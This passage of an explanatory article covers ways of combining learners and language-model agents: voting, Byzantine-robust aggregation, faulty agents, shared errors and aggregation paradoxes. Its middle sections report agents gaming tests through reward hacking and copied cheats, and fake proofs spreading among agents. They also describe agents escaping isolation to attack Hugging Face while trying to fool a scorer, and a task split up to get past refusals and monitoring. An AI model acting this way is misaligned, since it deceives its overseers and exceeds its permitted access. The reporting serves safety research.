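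Voting on longer stretches would take much more computation, because the agents' answers would have to match on every move. The computation needed to find enough matching answers grows like 1/*p*ᵐ for a stretch of *m* moves. At *p* = 0.99, that is a factor of 2.7 for 100 moves and about 23,000 for 1,000.

The method requires each handoff to lose essentially no information, which is possible in this puzzle because the positions of the discs describe the situation completely. It also requires that most of the agents almost never make the same mistake at the same step. If most of them would choose the same wrong move at one step in 100,000, a million-step run would contain ten such steps on average, and more voting wouldn't help.

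How often samples share mistakes also determines whether voting or longer thinking makes better use of a large budget on one question. In an example from Anchan and Sen, a model fails 16% of the time after brief thinking, and longer thinking can't reduce that below 8%. If all its brief samples succeed or fail together on a fifth of questions, a large vote fails about 0.2 × 16% = 3.2% of the time, so voting is better. If they succeed or fail together on more than about half of questions, the vote fails more than 8% of the time, so longer thinking is better.

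### Small models that answer separately

Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. *SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines small language models without letting them communicate. Each model answers a question several times. Its most common answer becomes its candidate, and the share of its answers that match the candidate is its confidence score. The system picks the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the model that did best on earlier test questions.

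Suppose one model answers a maths question with 12, 12 and 12, another with 15, 15 and 9, and a third with 7, 20 and 15. The system picks 12, which would be wrong if the first model were consistently mistaken. Wang and colleagues therefore choose combinations of models by rewarding each combination for the share of questions that at least one member can answer, and penalising it when one model is consistently wrong on questions that another gets right.

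With two models, this raised accuracy over the better of the two by up to 6.7% on competition maths, 5.7% on graduate-level science and 4.8% on school maths. The pair also beat Qwen 2.5 72B on science and school maths, and matched it on competition maths. The pair doesn't necessarily use less computation, because the small models answer repeatedly. Running a 24-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model three times each uses 3 × (24 + 7) = 93 billion parameters for every token position in an answer, more than the 72 billion used by running Qwen once.

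In three established methods where models debate, merge or check one another's answers, groups of small models scored up to 5.5% below their best member, while groups of larger models scored up to 2% above theirs. Wang and colleagues attributed 59.5% of the small models' failures to groupthink, in which models reinforced one another's wrong reasoning. Their small models included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, and newer ones may be better at correcting each other. Communication can also spread worse behaviour, including cheating.

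### What ten thousand agents add

The most prominent argument for large teams in 2026 was OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam is sceptical of such conclusions, arguing that extra agents mainly add speed because they can solve many problems at once. On harder problems, Naam argues, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam also says that experimental data are limited and that new evidence could change this assessment.

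Independent search has diminishing returns. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 10,000 attempts, 86% with 20,000 and 95% with 30,000. If each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed, the group needs ten times as many agents for the same odds.

Sharing partial results can change this calculation. Suppose a proof has three steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of finding all three, so 10,000 independent agents succeed only about 1% of the time. If all 10,000 work on the same step and share any success before moving to the next, they are almost certain to finish, with no more attempts at each step. This requires a reliable way to check the steps and some idea of what they are, which are more common in mathematics than in most fields. OpenAI's agents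 pooled their insights, so sharing may have helped them find the proof.

The proof alone can't show how much using a team helped. That would require a comparison with 10,000 agents working independently, or with fewer agents that thought for longer. Speed was certainly important, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do about a century of work for one agent. At that scale, solving problems faster is hard to distinguish from solving harder ones, because nobody would wait a hundred years for the single agent.

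The proof also says little about small learners, since a swarm of this kind depends on building one very capable model first.

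## What happens when some members fail, lie or cheat?

A group can lose a member and carry on, which a single model can't do. Spare members help most when a member stops, but that is the mildest fault a group can suffer. A member can also keep running and send bad outputs, by accident or on purpose, and its bad behaviour can spread to the others.

### Members that stop

Suppose a company runs five copies of its spam filter, and each is independently down 10% of the time. All five are down at once only 0.001% of the time. The bidding agents that had spare copies coped better with dropout for much the same reason. But if the five copies share a power supply that fails 1% of the time, the filter will be down at least 1% of the time, however many copies the company adds.

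The rest of the group must also be able to get the information that a lost member or message would have supplied. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between language-model agents in thousands of runs. In the simplest team, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which reported to a decider. Another team added a direct line from the worker to the decider. When messages were disrupted, the team with the direct line succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the simplest team.

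The direct line made almost no difference when the lost message was the original request to the worker, because there was then no evidence for it to carry. The direct line always carried an undamaged copy in this comparison, so the result shows the value of a second route that the fault doesn't affect.

Failures are harder to detect when part of the evidence is missing than when the whole message is. In the runs with complete detection records, every failure caused by a missing evidence message gave an immediate sign of trouble. When only part of the evidence was missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign, because the next agent accepted what it received and carried on.

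### Why one bad number ruins an average

Suppose five machines training a model together propose changing one parameter by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The mean is 20.8, although four of the five proposals are close to 1. A Byzantine member that knows the other numbers can move the mean to any value. Sending −9 instead of 100 makes it −1. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one such member, and federated averaging is a rule of this kind.

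Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of extreme values:

- The median is the middle value after sorting, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of bad members the rule should withstand. With *f* = 1 it drops 0.9 and 100, and gives 1.03.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, uses the one update that lies closest to its neighbours.

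With *n* members, the version of Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) works like this:

1. For each update, find the *n* − *f* updates nearest to it, counting itself.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The sum is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score.

In the example, Krum scores each update against its four nearest neighbours, counting the update itself. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.06 and 100 scores about 29,000. Krum therefore uses 1.0, which has the lowest score.

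The rules differ more when a model has many parameters. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they can produce an update that no machine sent. If three honest machines each send an update that raises a different parameter by 1, the median leaves all three unchanged. Krum keeps one machine's whole update and discards the rest. Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages the updates with the lowest scores.

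### What no robust rule can fix

All these rules work only if most of the machines are honest. If three machines send 1 and three send 9, you can't tell from the numbers which three are honest.

A majority isn't always enough either, because honest members with different data also disagree. Suppose five branches of the pizza shop each propose a value for the delivery model. Four send 4 and one sends 8. If the branch that sent 8 is lying, the honest branches all agree, and a robust rule has to output 4. But the 8 may come from the honest hill branch, and one of the other four may be lying. The honest values are then 4, 4, 4 and 8, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 3. The rule receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it outputs 4 again, and its squared error is 1.

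Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number for which it always holds that

squared error ≤ κ × variance of the honest members' values

With *f* bad members out of *n*, no rule can have a coefficient below

f/(n − 2f)

For the five branches, this limit is 1/3, the same as the ratio in the example. With 100 members, it is 0.125 if ten are bad, 2 if forty are and 24.5 if forty-nine are. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. By their bounds, with ten bad members out of 100, MultiKrum's coefficient is between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 90 updates, and Krum's is between 1.2 and 6.6.

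The error doesn't fade as training continues. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, assumed that the honest members' gradients differ from their mean by an average squared distance of at most G² + B² × (size of the mean gradient)². They proved that training can get stuck where the squared gradient is still about

κG²/(1 − κB²)

ignoring constants, whereas at a true minimum it would be zero. Doubling G quadruples this floor. Noise from using small batches of data adds to the error, but members can remove that part by averaging their own gradients over time. Averaging over time can't remove G, because the hill branch's deliveries are longer every day.

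Large differences also lower the share of bad members that a group can survive. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), that share is at most 1/(B² + 2), which is a half when B = 0 and a third when B = 1.

### Teams with one faulty agent

Language-model agents exchange arguments and code, which can't be combined by taking a median, so the damage a faulty agent does depends largely on who reads whose work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and tested the systems on programming, maths, translation and judging texts.

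| Structure | How the agents work | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several agents discuss a task under a senior agent | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents discuss the task as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The systems also differed in size, in their prompts and in which agent was faulty. In the linear systems the faulty agent wrote the code, whereas in one hierarchical system it was just one of two debaters. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of structure.

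In both experiments, the teams that coped had a second version of the information to fall back on. Hierarchy itself probably wasn't what helped, because Zhou and colleagues also tested a team with a supervisor, and it succeeded only 3.2% of the time with faults, no better than the chain. That supervisor relied on a single worker's evidence, while the senior agents in Huang and colleagues' systems could compare several answers.

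*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern after planting biased answers in networks of agents that predicted, for example, whether a patient would return to hospital. Decisions changed most in chains and rings, and least in densely connected networks. In a star-shaped network, a biased answer from the central agent did more damage than one from an agent at the edge.

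A second version is useful only if the agents judge it well. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) built teams with four strong agents, two weak ones and one that gave wrong answers while claiming complete confidence. When the agents relied on one another's stated confidence, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. When each agent instead scored its neighbours' answers itself and ignored the worst, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. This scoring roughly doubles the number of model calls.

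Without a central server, agents need more than an honest majority to be sure of agreeing, because a liar can tell different members different things. In the classical theory, *N* members are guaranteed to agree despite *B* Byzantine ones only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1, so tolerating one liar takes at least four members. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when they meet this condition. A suitable procedure exists in theory, but agents that merely follow a prompt may not carry it out.

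### Cheating that spreads

The bounds for robust aggregation assume a fixed number of bad members. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when honest members can turn bad, using 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

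Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work, so honest agents soon lose their majority in a team like this.

The 94% comes from a single OpenAI model. Other models also copied accepted cheats, but less often, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

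Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission. They may also copy cheats because the record shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copy even rejected ones.

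Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and none of it was labelled accepted. One planted member cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest members stayed silent. On another problem, none of the agents cheated, so the gap may partly reflect which problem the agents had.

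Cheating once also made agents more likely to cheat again. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Restarting members may be an easy way to slow the spread, at least if the shared record is cleared as well.

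### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard hacking test, intending them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

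Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they began to work together to fool its automatic scorer, although nobody had assigned them that aim. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

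Although the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, more than 90% of the 533 already established on the message board joined it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not raise their scores because the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

This was a single incident, and OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. The 90% figure also isn't typical of agents in general. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's experiments had control groups, so they are better evidence that agents change their behaviour because of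 what others do.

The agents were also similar from the start, because one internal model drove most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the share of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 5%. When nearly all the members are copies of one model, an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade many.

### Are many small parts easier to oversee?

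Groups of learners may well be easier for people to oversee than one large optimiser. Members that communicate in words leave a record, and METR could use it to work out which agent had given which jobs to whom. The steps inside a single network are much harder to read. An engineer can also limit what each member can access, and switch one off without stopping the rest.

Members can also watch for cheating and warn one another. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Mixing models from different developers might help further, since a model that refuses to copy cheats could interrupt the spread. Vaid didn't test mixed teams.

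The main difficulty is that testing each member alone reveals little about the group. Testing Vaid's agents one at a time would have found 7% cheating and missed the 94%. Members can also do harm together without any of them visibly misbehaving. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The tactic got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

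Readable messages help only if someone reads and understands them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know its significance, and the alert that exposed the attack came on July 19. The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the group. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs.

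The hope for combining small learners looks strongest when the learners really are small. A decision tree in a random forest can't leave a message for another tree or persuade it to cheat, and an engineer fixes in advance how the trees' votes combine. Each of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, ran on a highly capable model. Dividing the work among them meant that people had to oversee a large organisation of agents as well as one powerful model.

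Honest members also need some power to act. In a Google DeepMind experiment described on the website tbreak, a way of faking mathematical proofs spread among 100 agents through a shared library, and the swarm cleared its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. Letting every member block a result would have helped, but it would also let a single Byzantine member block honest work.

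## What can no method of combining learners do?

A group of learners can fail even when every member works as intended. Some limits are specific to one method. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the learners share, boosting can't replace successive rounds with more machines, and extra workers can't make up for infrequent communication. At least in theory, an ensemble of very wide models also predicts little better than one of those models. Other limits apply to whole classes of methods, however well designed.

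### When every member is wrong

Like a vote, a router or a judge that picks the best of several attempts can only give an answer that some member gave, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

where the all-wrong rate is the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this also limits the gain over the best single member. The gain can't exceed the share of cases that the best member gets wrong, minus the all-wrong rate.

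Engineers more often measure how strongly the errors of each pair of members are correlated, but this doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose three spam filters, A, B and C, are each wrong on half of all messages, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. Every pair then has an error correlation of zero. At least three sets of error patterns fit this description, with the patterns in each set equally likely:

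| Which filters are wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None; A and B; A and C; B and C | 0 | 3/4 |
| None; A; B; C; A and B; A and C; B and C; all three | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| A; B; C; all three | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The filters that are never all wrong together have the least accurate majority vote. A perfect selector would always find a right answer among them, but the right answer is usually in the minority. The rate at which all the filters are wrong together therefore shows how well selection could work, but does not predict how well a particular rule will work.

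Pairwise correlations can be especially misleading for large groups. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions and errs independently on 20% of the rest. The correlation between two models' errors is only 0.17, which looks harmless. With ten models, the independent errors almost never make all ten wrong on the same question, but all ten still fail together on 5% of questions, and adding more models can't lower that rate.

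Chen found signs of this in 67 language models from 21 providers. On a test of open-ended mathematics, all 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A standard correlation model predicted only 2.3%. It gives each language model a hidden score on each question and counts the answer as wrong if the score is too low. The scores follow bell curves, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models errs together. Although this kind of model underestimated the shared failures in Chen's test, it still predicts a limit on voting. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simpler version, with the same correlation for every pair. If each model is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, even a vote of unlimited models is wrong about 12% of the time.

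The 5.2% is uncertain because it counts only 17 questions, and the plausible range is 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen also left out versions of models built for long reasoning, and the best model in the pool scored only 83.6%, so a stronger pool would probably have a lower rate. Some of the 17 could be errors in the official answers, and a person would have to check them to tell those errors from mistakes the models share. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of the questions in a test about images, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer.

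The ceiling also depends on the format of the questions. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all of them were wrong on 10 of 79 questions. The smaller pool had fewer chances to succeed, but guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 20 models guess among four options, all of them miss only 0.3% of the time. A lucky guess raises the ceiling even though nobody could know to select it, so multiple-choice tests can make combining models look more promising than it is.

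Routers also struggle to reach the ceiling set by perfect selection. On an easier mix of tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. A simple trained router gained half a point on held-out questions, which could easily be chance. Two stronger routers did worse than always using the best model. When Chen gave a language model a description of each candidate's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the same candidate every time. The text of a question apparently gives little sign of which model will get it right.

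Voting did no better. Across all 455 possible groups of three models, the majority vote was on average 2 percentage points less accurate than the best member on the easier tests and 10 points less accurate on a harder one. But among models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

### Constructing an answer that no member gave

A group can exceed the ceiling if it constructs an answer instead of choosing one. Suppose one model always gets the first step of two-step problems right and the second wrong, while another does the reverse. Both get every problem wrong, so the all-wrong rate is 100%, but a group that picks the right version of each step solves every problem. Voting on single moves helped the agents that solved the million-move puzzle in a similar way.

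The ceiling still applies to each step. If there is a 1% chance that every member gets a given step wrong, independently of the other steps, the group can solve at most 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of 20-step problems. To reach that limit, the group also needs some way to recognise a right step.

Averaging numbers is another way to construct a new answer. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway. For each task they averaged 30 answers from each model, then averaged a pool of ten answers from each. In all eight tasks, the pooled average had a smaller error than the average error of its members. With the error measure used here, as with squared error, the pooled average can never do worse than that, so only the size of the improvement is informative.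 For the subway, the average error of the members was 110% of the true figure, and the error of the pooled average was 72%.

Beating each model's own average is a harder test, and the pool passed it for all three models on only three of the eight tasks. Claude's average was best on two and Gemini's on three, so nobody could have relied on one model being best every time. Over all eight tasks, the pool's average error was 22%, compared with 29% for the best single model, GPT-5. But that lead depends on the subway task. Without it, Gemini's error was 12% and the pool's was 15%.

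### Do stronger language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for shared companies.

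Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend is unlikely to arise just because stronger models have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. The trend is fairly well supported for models up to early 2025, but it's less clear whether it has continued, because neither study covers models from 2026.

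Later work shows what shared errors do to a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models in the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. On a similar data set, the panel scored 6.5 points below its best member. In both tests, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences that models read differently from people.

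Questions about law, where the answers are less a matter of opinion, gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an error correlation of ρ, this happens at a rate of

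p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.2%. In experiments with classifiers that read the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance was slightly higher for mixed pairs. An engineer choosing a second model to check the first should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

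Choosing models by their behaviour may work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well two models' texts compress together, since texts with similar structure compress better. They chose groups of five models whose texts differed in structure, and these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability.

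The models still differ, though. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of top-scoring models gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on one broad test. On some tasks, agreement can be strong evidence that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed unanimously on 85% of a set of maths problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On two tests of science and general knowledge, however, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among a model's own repeated answers was a weak sign of correctness, and least useful for the most consistent frontier model.

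### Why teams don't defer to their best member

Members that discuss a problem could in principle work out who is right and adopt that answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four language models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. In some runs they told the team which member had the most expertise on each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 questions per test:

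| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (HLE) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1%, measured against perfect selection on every question. But the uninformed team was clearly worse than the best single model only in mathematics. Its other shortfalls were at most two points and could easily be due to chance.

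Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests. No real team would have that information, because the experimenters used the correct answers to identify the expert. Still, these runs show most clearly that teams fail to defer to their experts. A team that copied the expert's answers would have matched perfect selection, scoring 88.8% on graduate science instead of 83%.

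An experiment with older, smaller models suggests why. A team of agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's own. Telling the others who the expert was didn't help, as the team's ranking still had 82% more error than the expert's.

In the transcripts, the other agents tended to propose a position between the expert's and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. If one forecaster knows that a pizza will take 30 minutes and three others guess 20, averaging the four gives 22.5. Larger teams diluted the expert's view further. Compromising also protected teams from a member trying to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that member's view too.

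This is a weakness of particular models, and some combining methods avoid it. Hedge, for example, would shift its weight towards the expert if the group learned the right answers afterwards and the same member kept being right.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Groups that vote on several connected questions face a further problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose the judges vote like this:

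| | Valid contract? | Broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the premises, this happens 9.4% of the time with three judges and close to 25% of the time with a very large court.

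In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. When the questions include two premises and their conjunction, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It counts all members equally.
- It decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition, and treats every proposition alike.
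- It always gives a consistent verdict on every proposition.

With three judges, the proof is short. Because the court counts judges equally and treats propositions alike, whether it accepts a proposition depends only on the number of votes. If two votes are enough, the court accepts "valid contract", "broke it" and "not liable", which is a contradiction. If two votes aren't enough, the court must accept "no valid contract", which has one vote. One vote is then enough, so the court also accepts "liable", which contradicts "no valid contract".

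A group can avoid this problem by giving up any one of the conditions. In this example, majority voting gives consistent judgments if the court never includes both a judge who accepts only the contract and a judge who accepts only the breach. The court could also let one judge decide everything, or leave a question open unless all the judges agree.

The most practical option is often to treat some propositions differently from others. The judges can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which makes the defendant liable here, or vote only on the conclusion, which doesn't. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises correctly finds the defendant liable 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. But if only one premise is true, voting on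 the premises wrongly finds the defendant liable 17% of the time, compared with 11%.

Language-model agents can have the same problem. If they vote separately on each claim in a report, the report may contradict itself even though every agent's draft was consistent. Choosing one agent's whole draft avoids this, much as Krum keeps one machine's whole update, but the report can then be no better than the best draft.

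### What "no free lunch" means

David Wolpert, who proposed stacking, and William Macready proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns searches among a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite set of possible scores. If every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is given equal weight, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice will find any given sequence of scores equally often after the same number of tests.

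Suppose the pizza shop can try three oven temperatures, each of which may be good or bad. There are eight possible combinations of good and bad. Whatever order the shop tests the temperatures in, it finds a good one on the first test in four of the eight combinations, and within the first two tests in six of them.

Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning in 1996. It applies when predictions are scored as right or wrong on cases outside the training data. If three messages are new and all eight ways of labelling them are equally likely, any filter, whether a random forest, a huge neural network or a coin toss, will get an average of 1.5 right.

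These theorems would mean that no method is better than any other in practice only if every assignment of scores or labels were equally likely. In that case, the training data would not help to predict new cases. Real problems have more structure. Messages that resemble known spam are more likely to be spam, and an oven temperature close to a good one is probably decent. A method can do better than others on such problems, but it then does worse on problems that mostly don't arise.

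The theorems also apply to a single large optimiser, so neither a group of small learners nor one large model is better on every possible problem.

Averaging can lower expected squared error even without information about which learner is right. The 1996 result is for right-or-wrong scoring and doesn't cover this case. Suppose two filters disagree on whether to label a new message 0 or 1, and either label is equally likely to be correct. Each filter has an expected squared error of 0.5, while their average prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. A single model could get the same benefit by predicting 0.5.
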